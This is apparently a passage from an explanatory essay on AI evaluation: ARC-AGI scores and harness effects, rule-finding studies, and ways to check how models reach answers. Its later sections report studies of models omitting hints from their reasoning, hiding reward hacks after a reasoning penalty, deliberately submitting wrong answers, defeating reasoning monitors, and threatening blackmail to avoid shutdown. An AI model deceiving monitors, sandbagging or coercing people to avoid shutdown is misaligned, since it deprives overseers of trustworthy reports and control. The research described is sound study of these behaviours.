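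In December 2024, Chollet and his colleagues tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It solved 76% of a different set of 100 puzzles at a low effort setting and 88% at a high one. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, for $11.64 a puzzle, and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2, for $15.72.

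When ARC-AGI-3 came out that month, every leading model scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. The table shows some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
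| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to almost 100% in about six months. The table also shows that a high score on one version can be a poor guide to performance on the next. GPT-5.6 solved more than 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored less than 8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If the grid puzzles require a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, a model that solves nearly all of them should have done better at simple games that people learn in a few minutes.

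### One model, two scores

Part of the explanation may be the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry information from one turn to the next only in notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

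| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's low scores with the Standard harness mostly reflect how well it decided what to write down. They can't mean that it was unable to work out the rules of the games, because it did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the Standard harness at the highest.

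ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also gives every company's models the same conditions. But people who play the games remember earlier turns without writing anything down, so the Provider Adapter's conditions are closer to theirs in this respect. The foundation started reporting scores from both harnesses only after testing Astra. The July scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 therefore probably came from the Standard harness, and the fair comparison for Opus 5's 30.16% is Astra's 62.7%.

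An even larger effect had appeared before the launch, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one public game without a special harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University. The researchers had developed the harness using a few of the public games. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that models could perceive the grids well enough, since the right strategy could produce a near-perfect score. It intended the games to test reasoning, not perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper about a system for playing the games, has the subtitle "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". So even people who have studied these games closely disagree about what is needed to solve them.

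The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves. The harness is a working lookup table, like Block's conversation machine, and is one reason the official scores come only from private games.

### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, the foundation expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems. Even a system that solved a game would probably need many more actions than a person to learn how the game worked. Astra disproved this when, with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of the levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is demanding because it excludes everyone who failed to complete the level.

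ARC Prize says the expectation still holds for brute-force methods, but that the leading models show a more all-or-nothing pattern. Once they have worked out how a game works, they play about as efficiently as people.

But only moves in the game count as actions. A model can consider thousands of moves between two turns without affecting its score, much as Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of sequences before each chess move. Astra's low number of actions therefore shows that it learned a lot from each move, but not that it used little computation. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. The people in the study received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

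### The notation that Astra invented

Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. For each game, it made up a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. In one game, the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms by clicking controls. Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes to the mechanisms with colour numbers 8 and 10. It also recorded where to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the rotation control. In another game, it noted the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

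Another harness let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for fights and another to predict the patrols' movements. A fourth checked the predictions against what happened. Together, these programs form an explicit model of the game, which is more than the world-model theorem requires of a capable agent.

These notes and programs are better evidence than an explanation a model gives afterwards, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried a 1. In the Standard harness, Astra's notes are its only memory, so any information it uses from earlier turns has to be in them. But Astra got its highest scores with the Provider Adapter, where much of the reasoning is hidden from the testers.

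Records of earlier models show that winning a level doesn't prove that a model understood it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of games played by the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. The models also often mistook a game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

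### How people solve the grid puzzles

The forecast that machines will need human methods to solve ARC also depends on what those methods are. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 puzzles from the original ARC to 260 people and recorded every change they made to the answer grid. The 40 people in the first experiment solved 89.5% of the puzzles within three attempts, and the 220 in the second solved 80.1%.

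People seem to do most of the important work before they draw anything. In the second experiment, they typically looked at a puzzle for about 25 seconds before their first change, and longer if it was harder. A puzzle's difficulty was unrelated to how directly they worked after that, the size of the grid, the number of colours or the number of changes needed. Puzzles were harder when the rule combined more ideas. Over the two-hour session, people started to draw sooner but became slightly less accurate, so practice didn't seem to make them better at finding rules.

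People didn't all proceed the same way. Ahn and colleagues measured what share of their changes each pair of participants had in common. The overlap was much smaller on harder puzzles, with a correlation of −0.83 between overlap and difficulty. They interpret this as a divergence in strategy. Some of the drop must have a simpler cause, because people who reach different answers will also colour different cells. Two people can also colour the same cells after thinking about the puzzle differently.

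People often gave the same wrong answer. In one puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people gave the correct answer on their first attempt, but more gave one of three wrong answers. People who make the same mistake have probably found the same alternative rule in the examples. Any small set of examples fits more than one rule, and in an ARC puzzle only the answer the designer had in mind counts as correct. To do well, a solver must therefore tend to prefer the same rules as the designers, whether or not it thinks as they do.

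### Right answers from unintended rules

To find out which rules models use, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 tasks that are simpler than most ARC puzzles. Each is about one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers put each stated rule into one of three classes:

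- **Intended:** the rule uses the concept the designers had in mind.
- **Unintended:** the rule fits all the examples but uses something else.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one task, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. One person and o3 both found the intended rule, which is to select the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by their code numbers and returned the one with the second-smallest number. This rule also fitted the examples and gave the right answer. The table shows how that can happen in a simplified version with three cells of different colours.

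| Row of colour numbers | Colour in the middle | Second-smallest number |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 6, 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 5, 3, 7 | 3 | 5 |

If the examples and the test all look like the first two rows, both rules get the same score. They give different answers on the third row because Claude's rule depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours.

When the tasks were given as text, o3 produced the correct grid 75.6% of the time, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers, and about the same share of Gemini's, came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. In their stated rules, people wrote more about objects and shapes, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

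With images instead of text, o3 solved only 29.2% of the tasks but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. It often understood what to do but misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. With text, it solved 75.6% of the tasks but stated the intended rule in about 57%, based on the class percentages. Its score therefore understated its grasp of the concepts with images and overstated it with text.

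The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. Nobody collected rules from people who answered incorrectly, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures, so they couldn't have used a shortcut that depends on colour numbers, though Beger and colleagues acknowledge that they might if they saw the text version.

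The models may also not have used the rules they stated. Although the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, a model could solve a task one way and then describe a different method that fits its answer. The researchers also ran each model three times on 48 tasks, and the stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. All three models are from 2025, so these percentages don't apply to GPT-6 or its successors.

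### Using the same rule in other ways

Someone who has understood that the answer is the middle colour can do more than fill in one cell. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested models on five other uses of a rule:

1. Write a program that carries out the rule.
2. Judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it.
3. Make up a new pair that does.
4. Repair a pair that breaks the rule.
5. Work backwards from an output to a possible input.

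The study tested five models from early 2026 on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, and two Chinese models solved 63% and 73%. But the models passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team wrote for the study.

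Part of the striking drop in the second result is arithmetic, because a solver that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort. The team confirmed that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the usual way, but didn't formally study how often people pass all five tests.

Models also contradicted themselves. When a model wrote a correct program for a rule but then answered another test about the same rule incorrectly, its answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. The figure was bound to be low, because a correct program will disagree with most wrong answers. Each test also took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to find the rule again and may have found a different one. Still, a person who understood the rule well enough to program it would probably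 not forget it so easily.

### What readers see and how models sort puzzles

People can usually tell which concept a ConceptARC puzzle is about. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) asked someone who hadn't helped create a new set of 1,600 puzzles to assign one of the 16 concepts to each. The person chose the intended concept 96.75% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether models sort the puzzles in the same way. They recorded a model's internal activity after it had read a puzzle's three examples, and measured how close the patterns for different puzzles were. They calculated how often a puzzle was closer to one that shared a given feature than to one that didn't, which would be 50% by chance. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects.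 For puzzles that shared a concept, it was 64.5%.

So the model's internal patterns reflect what a solver has to do to the grid more than the idea that a reader notices. A puzzle about moving the objects inside a box may be closer to one about moving the objects above a line than to one about recolouring the objects inside a box. Sorting by operation isn't necessarily worse, because "move the selected objects" is also an abstract idea, and a solver needs it to produce the answer. Nobody asked people to sort the puzzles this way, and they might have done so just as easily. The authors also note that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the model relies on these patterns when it answers.

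Each of these puzzles has ten test grids instead of the usual one, which makes the score more informative. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Lack of information was one likely cause. A small network that the researchers trained on the puzzles' own examples solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles with three examples of each, and for 58.3% with 24. For Qwen, the researchers had checked that three examples were enough to determine the rule. A model that often solves at least one grid but seldom all ten either has a rule that works only some of the time or applies a good rule unreliably.

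### Two readings of the scores

The foundation argues that ARC scores showed when an important ability arrived, and that most benchmarks missed this change. Between 2019 and 2024, language models grew enormously and improved on most other benchmarks, but they still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose only when models such as o3 began to reason at length before answering. Over the following year, the same kind of model made coding agents widely useful.

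The ConceptARC results support part of this account. Given the tasks as text, GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, solved only 14.6% of them, while o3 solved 77.1% at medium effort without tools. Even if a quarter of o3's correct answers used unintended rules, it was far better than GPT-4o at finding rules of any kind. Astra's play is stronger evidence, because it learned private games from very few moves, and its notes and programs contain the kind of model the designers wanted to test for. Astra could still have practiced on similar games, though. The foundation had warned that developers could train an AI model on large numbers of lookalikes.

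It believes that something like this happened with the grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions, until private puzzles no longer differ much from those it has practised on. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. This is ARC's colour code, but the instructions didn't mention ARC or any colours, so the model must have learned the code in training.

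In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "%", which leaves every rule about shapes and positions intact. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, so some of its success depended on the familiar digits. But it still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them, so familiarity with the format can't fully explain its success.

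The other reading is that high scores overstate how far models share people's abstractions. The failures on new uses of a rule, the inconsistent results across ten test grids, and the rules stated in the ConceptARC study all support this. The evidence is limited to grid puzzles, and it comes from models of 2025 and early 2026 or from open models much weaker than GPT-6. It is good evidence that a model could reach a high score on ARC-AGI-1 without reliably using the concepts the benchmark's designers had in mind. The models that solved ARC-AGI-3 have yet to be tested for the same weakness.

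The two readings are compatible because they are about different processes that solving ARC might require. Models that do well on private puzzles and games very probably have some general way to work out unfamiliar rules from little evidence, at least for problems of this kind. But models have also earned high scores, often without seeing a grid as people do, in terms of objects and their relations. Chollet's original claim combined the two, since he expected a solver to start from the same basic knowledge as people and therefore to be useful across roughly the same range of tasks.

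That range is the least supported part of the claim so far. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The gap between GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 fits this objection, although the harness may account for some of it. The foundation said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the work people would want AGI to do.

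## What evidence beyond the score can show

The ARC studies went beyond scores by asking models to state their rules and by reading the notes they kept during games. Researchers can also change the questions, examine a model's internal activity, or study its mistakes. Each method's value as evidence of how a model reached its answers depends on which other explanations of the score it rules out.

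### Changing a detail that shouldn't matter

An altered-item test changes something that the intended process would ignore or could easily handle, then checks whether accuracy drops. For example, asking about Buffalo instead of Dallas reveals test-takers that have only memorised the Dallas question.

If accuracy falls after a change to the questions, the system was relying on something that the change disturbed. When Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols, GPT-5.2 lost about 18% of its successes on ARC-AGI-1 and 35% on ARC-AGI-2. The test can't show whether the model had learned rules tied to particular digits or whether the symbols were harder for it to process, which would matter more on puzzles that were already difficult for it.

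*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows how a system can come to depend on an irrelevant detail. It studies agents that learned to use tools through reinforcement learning (training by reward). In the artificial training data, a superficial cue in the prompt tended to accompany tasks that called for a certain tool. Agents learned to pick the tool from the cue instead of working out whether the task needed it. This shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task was below about 80%. It also disappeared when agents were rewarded for using tools only where necessary.

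A tester needs items where the cue is misleading to distinguish such an agent from one that thinks about the task. *Spurious Tool Use* also suggests that agents may become more prone to the shortcut as they get better at using a tool, so a rising score isn't evidence that they avoid it.

People also make mistakes when a problem is altered, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. If the cards instead describe four drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, the logic is the same, but most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage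 person.

A fair test therefore also gives both versions to people and compares the drops in accuracy. Suppose people's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and a model's from 95% to 60%. Added difficulty might explain 10 of the 35 points the model lost. This assumes the change disrupts both equally, which is often doubtful. For example, people see ARC puzzles as coloured pictures, so replacing the digits wouldn't affect them.

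Steady accuracy is also limited evidence, because it rules out only shortcuts that the change would have broken. For example, a model with a stored list of every town's state capital would pass the Buffalo test.

### What a model writes while it works

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be a complete record of how they reached the answer. Much of the computation happens inside the network between one word and the next, and training can reward a correct answer whether or not the text mentions what led to it.

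In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how much models leave out of their written reasoning. They added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor says the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

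The models mentioned improper hints, such as a statement that the model had unauthorised access to the answer, even less often. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* gives rates of 20% for Claude and 29% for DeepSeek R1. Claude's explanations averaged 2,064 tokens (words or parts of words) when they left the hint out and 1,439 when they mentioned it. The Decoder interprets the extra length as effort spent on misleading justifications, but the models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which probably take longer to explain anyway.

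A model can leave a hint out of its written steps and still give the reasoning that produced its answer. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. A hint favouring A might lead a model to look for arguments for A, and those arguments might then produce its answer. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the question alone led the model to that answer, because a hint favouring B might have produced equally good arguments for B.

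Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

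Suppose the 26% increase means the model hacked 26% more often. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there would be 126, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones fell by about a tenth. Anyone who tracked hacking by the words in the reasoning would have thought it had fallen by more than half.

The penalty was probably the cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

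Even detailed reasoning can mislead readers. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of what the earlier GPT-6 Astra had done for violations. It missed 19% of the records with a violation when it was given only the actions, but 51% when it also had the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI hasn't explained the difference or said how many records the comparison covered. Plausible justifications in the reasoning may have made some violations look acceptable. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

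Written reasoning is better evidence when a model can't do the task without it. Astra's notes in the Standard harness, for example, were its only memory of earlier turns. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

Researchers can also edit what a model writes to find out whether it affects what the model does. In a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models sometimes wrote that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the models took more covert actions when the researchers removed these remarks and fewer when they added them. The remarks therefore influenced what the models did, although there may have been other influences that the models didn't write down.

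### The step through Texas

Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of intervention inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out how it completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They first built a replacement model, an approximate copy that uses 30 million features, many of them easy to interpret, in place of the original's neurons. They then traced which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Another route led directly from Dallas to Austin.

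Since the tracing describes only the copy, they tested its predictions on the original model:

- When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened, but those for naming a capital hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
- When they replaced the features for Texas with features for California, which they had found using the same sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

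The third result is the most informative. If the model had relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, changing the intermediate state wouldn't have made it answer Sacramento. But the experiment doesn't show how much each route contributes without intervention. The researchers suppressed one state and activated another, which may have given the two-step route more influence than it normally has.

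A reader of the question could correctly guess that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, though that guess would leave out the direct route. The same reader would probably also guess that the model carries a 1 when it adds 36 and 59, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of that. Both guesses seem equally good from the wording of the questions, and only the experiments distinguished them.

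Lindsey and colleagues say their method of internal analysis gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas result therefore shows that a language model can take the two steps without writing them down, but not that it usually does so or that another model would. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

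Newer methods, such as Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, try to cover more of what a model represents. One module describes the model's internal activity in words, and another reconstructs the activity from the description. The Decoder reports that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's visible reasoning never mentioned a test. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and these aren't necessarily true. A description also can't show that the model acted on the thought it describes.

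Another Anthropic study, from July 2026, did intervene. It used a method called J-lens to find representations that influence what a model might say later, even if it never says it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it replied. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes threatened the executive. Some of its restraint therefore depended on recognising the test, though a reader of the original transcripts might have attributed it to good values alone.

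The Insider also reports that a model without this whole set of representations still produces fluent text and recalls facts, but can no longer reason in several steps. Testers could run an internal version of the missing-input test by switching the representations off and seeing which items the model still gets right, since it evidently wouldn't need them for those items. Failures would be harder to interpret, because the intervention might have damaged something else.

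### Why failure isn't a surer guide

A system that gets a low score must lack something the benchmark's items require, but what it lacks may have little to do with the ability the benchmark is named for. Most items have side demands, such as following a strict answer format or remembering earlier turns, and a system that fails one of these can look as if it lacks the ability itself.

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone made this argument about comparisons between people and machines. Some image-recognition networks confidently label pictures that look like meaningless static to people. That doesn't establish that the networks see differently from people, because people are free to call the picture static, while the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from the network's labels, people picked the same label as the network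 more often than chance would predict.

Similar obstacles affect language models. A model may do badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, yet still assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. To answer correctly, the model must be able to report a judgement about language, in addition to having learned the grammar. Millière and Rathkopf argue that assuming a model's failure always reveals a lack of competence is a form of bias, when people's failures often have other explanations.

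Researchers can check whether a side demand caused a failure by removing it and testing again. Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the harness that preserved its reasoning between turns, which means that much of its failure without that harness came from the limits on its memory. But help can also supply part of the solution. The Duke researchers developed their harness for Claude Opus 4.6 on some of the public games, so the harness may have contained some of the strategy that the model was supposed to find. Interpreting a gain like this requires knowing whether the help included anything about how to solve the task.

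A model can also fail on purpose. The Decoder describes a case from the OpenAI and Apollo study in which a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning but submitted only five, changing two of them to wrong ones. Nobody could have known from its score alone that it had the answers.

Sometimes a model fails a question because the question is flawed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined how 66 models did on 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects. For each question, it calculated the correlation between getting that question right and doing well on the rest. One good question had a correlation of 0.84, but others had correlations close to zero or negative, and some models that did well overall did worse on them. Such a question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case failing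 it doesn't show that a model lacks an ability.

Knowing which wrong answer a system gave is often more useful than knowing that it failed. For example, the answers "New York" to the question about Buffalo and 901 to 555 + 446 each point to a particular incomplete method. Benchmarks usually record only that an answer was wrong.

### A theory that links several measurements

Because any single result has several explanations, Freiesleben argues that a claim about an ability such as reasoning needs a theory that connects it to other things researchers can measure. The procedure has four steps:

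1. State how the ability relates to narrow tasks and to other abilities. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from psychology, in which performance on narrow tasks makes up broad abilities such as reasoning, and a general factor explains why these abilities correlate.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing sequences or solving syllogisms. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should agree closely. If people will use the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, it should also predict success at that.
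3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average, calculate it for many models, and check whether it correlates with measures of other abilities as the theory predicts.
4. If it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

Some studies suggest that a language model can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. This would be unexpected under the theory, which describes people. Either the benchmarks are faulty or the theory doesn't fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have much less experience than psychologists in validating tests. That is reasonable for now, but if language models can reason without an ability that people need, someone who always blamed the benchmarks would never discover it.

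Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's inferential account does little to explain what reasoning is, and notes that Kane accepts the need for a network of relations when the ability is abstract. The network can therefore define the ability, while the inferential account governs how people use the score.

Borsboom's causal account is harder to reconcile with Freiesleben's. Its defenders could cite analysis of a model's internals as evidence that reasoning exists inside it. Freiesleben replies that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, and not for reasoning as a whole. Borsboom also objects to relying on correlations, but Freiesleben argues that a real common cause would produce them, so a claim about an ability should at least be backed by them.

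That makes the network more useful for rejecting claims about process than for proving them. If scores on a supposed reasoning test don't correlate with any other measure of reasoning, something is wrong with the test or the theory, but a correlation may only mean that the models share a shortcut. Swapping Texas for California meets Borsboom's stricter standard, but only for one step in one model's answer to one question.

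### Publishing the answers to each item

Researchers can check these relations only if they have each model's result on each item, but they usually discard these results after calculating the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that researchers should publish them by default, along with the models' responses and the test conditions. Its archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

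One of its examples is a set of simple deduction problems from the bAbI benchmark. In one problem, wolves are afraid of mice, mice are afraid of wolves, and Emily is a wolf. The solver has to say what Emily is afraid of, and the answer is mice. The analysis grouped about 1,000 such problems by which models tended to get them right. The table shows how many problems with each correct answer fell into each group.

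| Correct answer | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 221 | 3 | 0 |
| Wolf | 6 | 326 | 0 |
| Sheep | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The groups match the answers almost perfectly, though the name of the animal shouldn't matter if the problems measured only deduction, because the steps are the same. Some models may tend to say "wolf" because wolves are frightening, and so do well on the second group whatever the problem says. Someone reading the problems would have no reason to suspect this, and the problems would probably all get the same demand rating for logical reasoning. The grouping doesn't prove that any particular model ignores the premises, but it gives testers a reason to try changing only which animals fear which, while keeping the rest of the wording.

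If items are published, models may learn the answers in training. According to the paper, publication also makes it easier for developers to filter the items out and for outsiders to detect leaks. Under its proposal, evaluators could keep some items private or publish them after a delay. A delay seems essential for any benchmark still in use.

The records also have to cover enough models. OpenEval has between 11 and 252 models per dataset. With 11 models, two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about 12% of the time.
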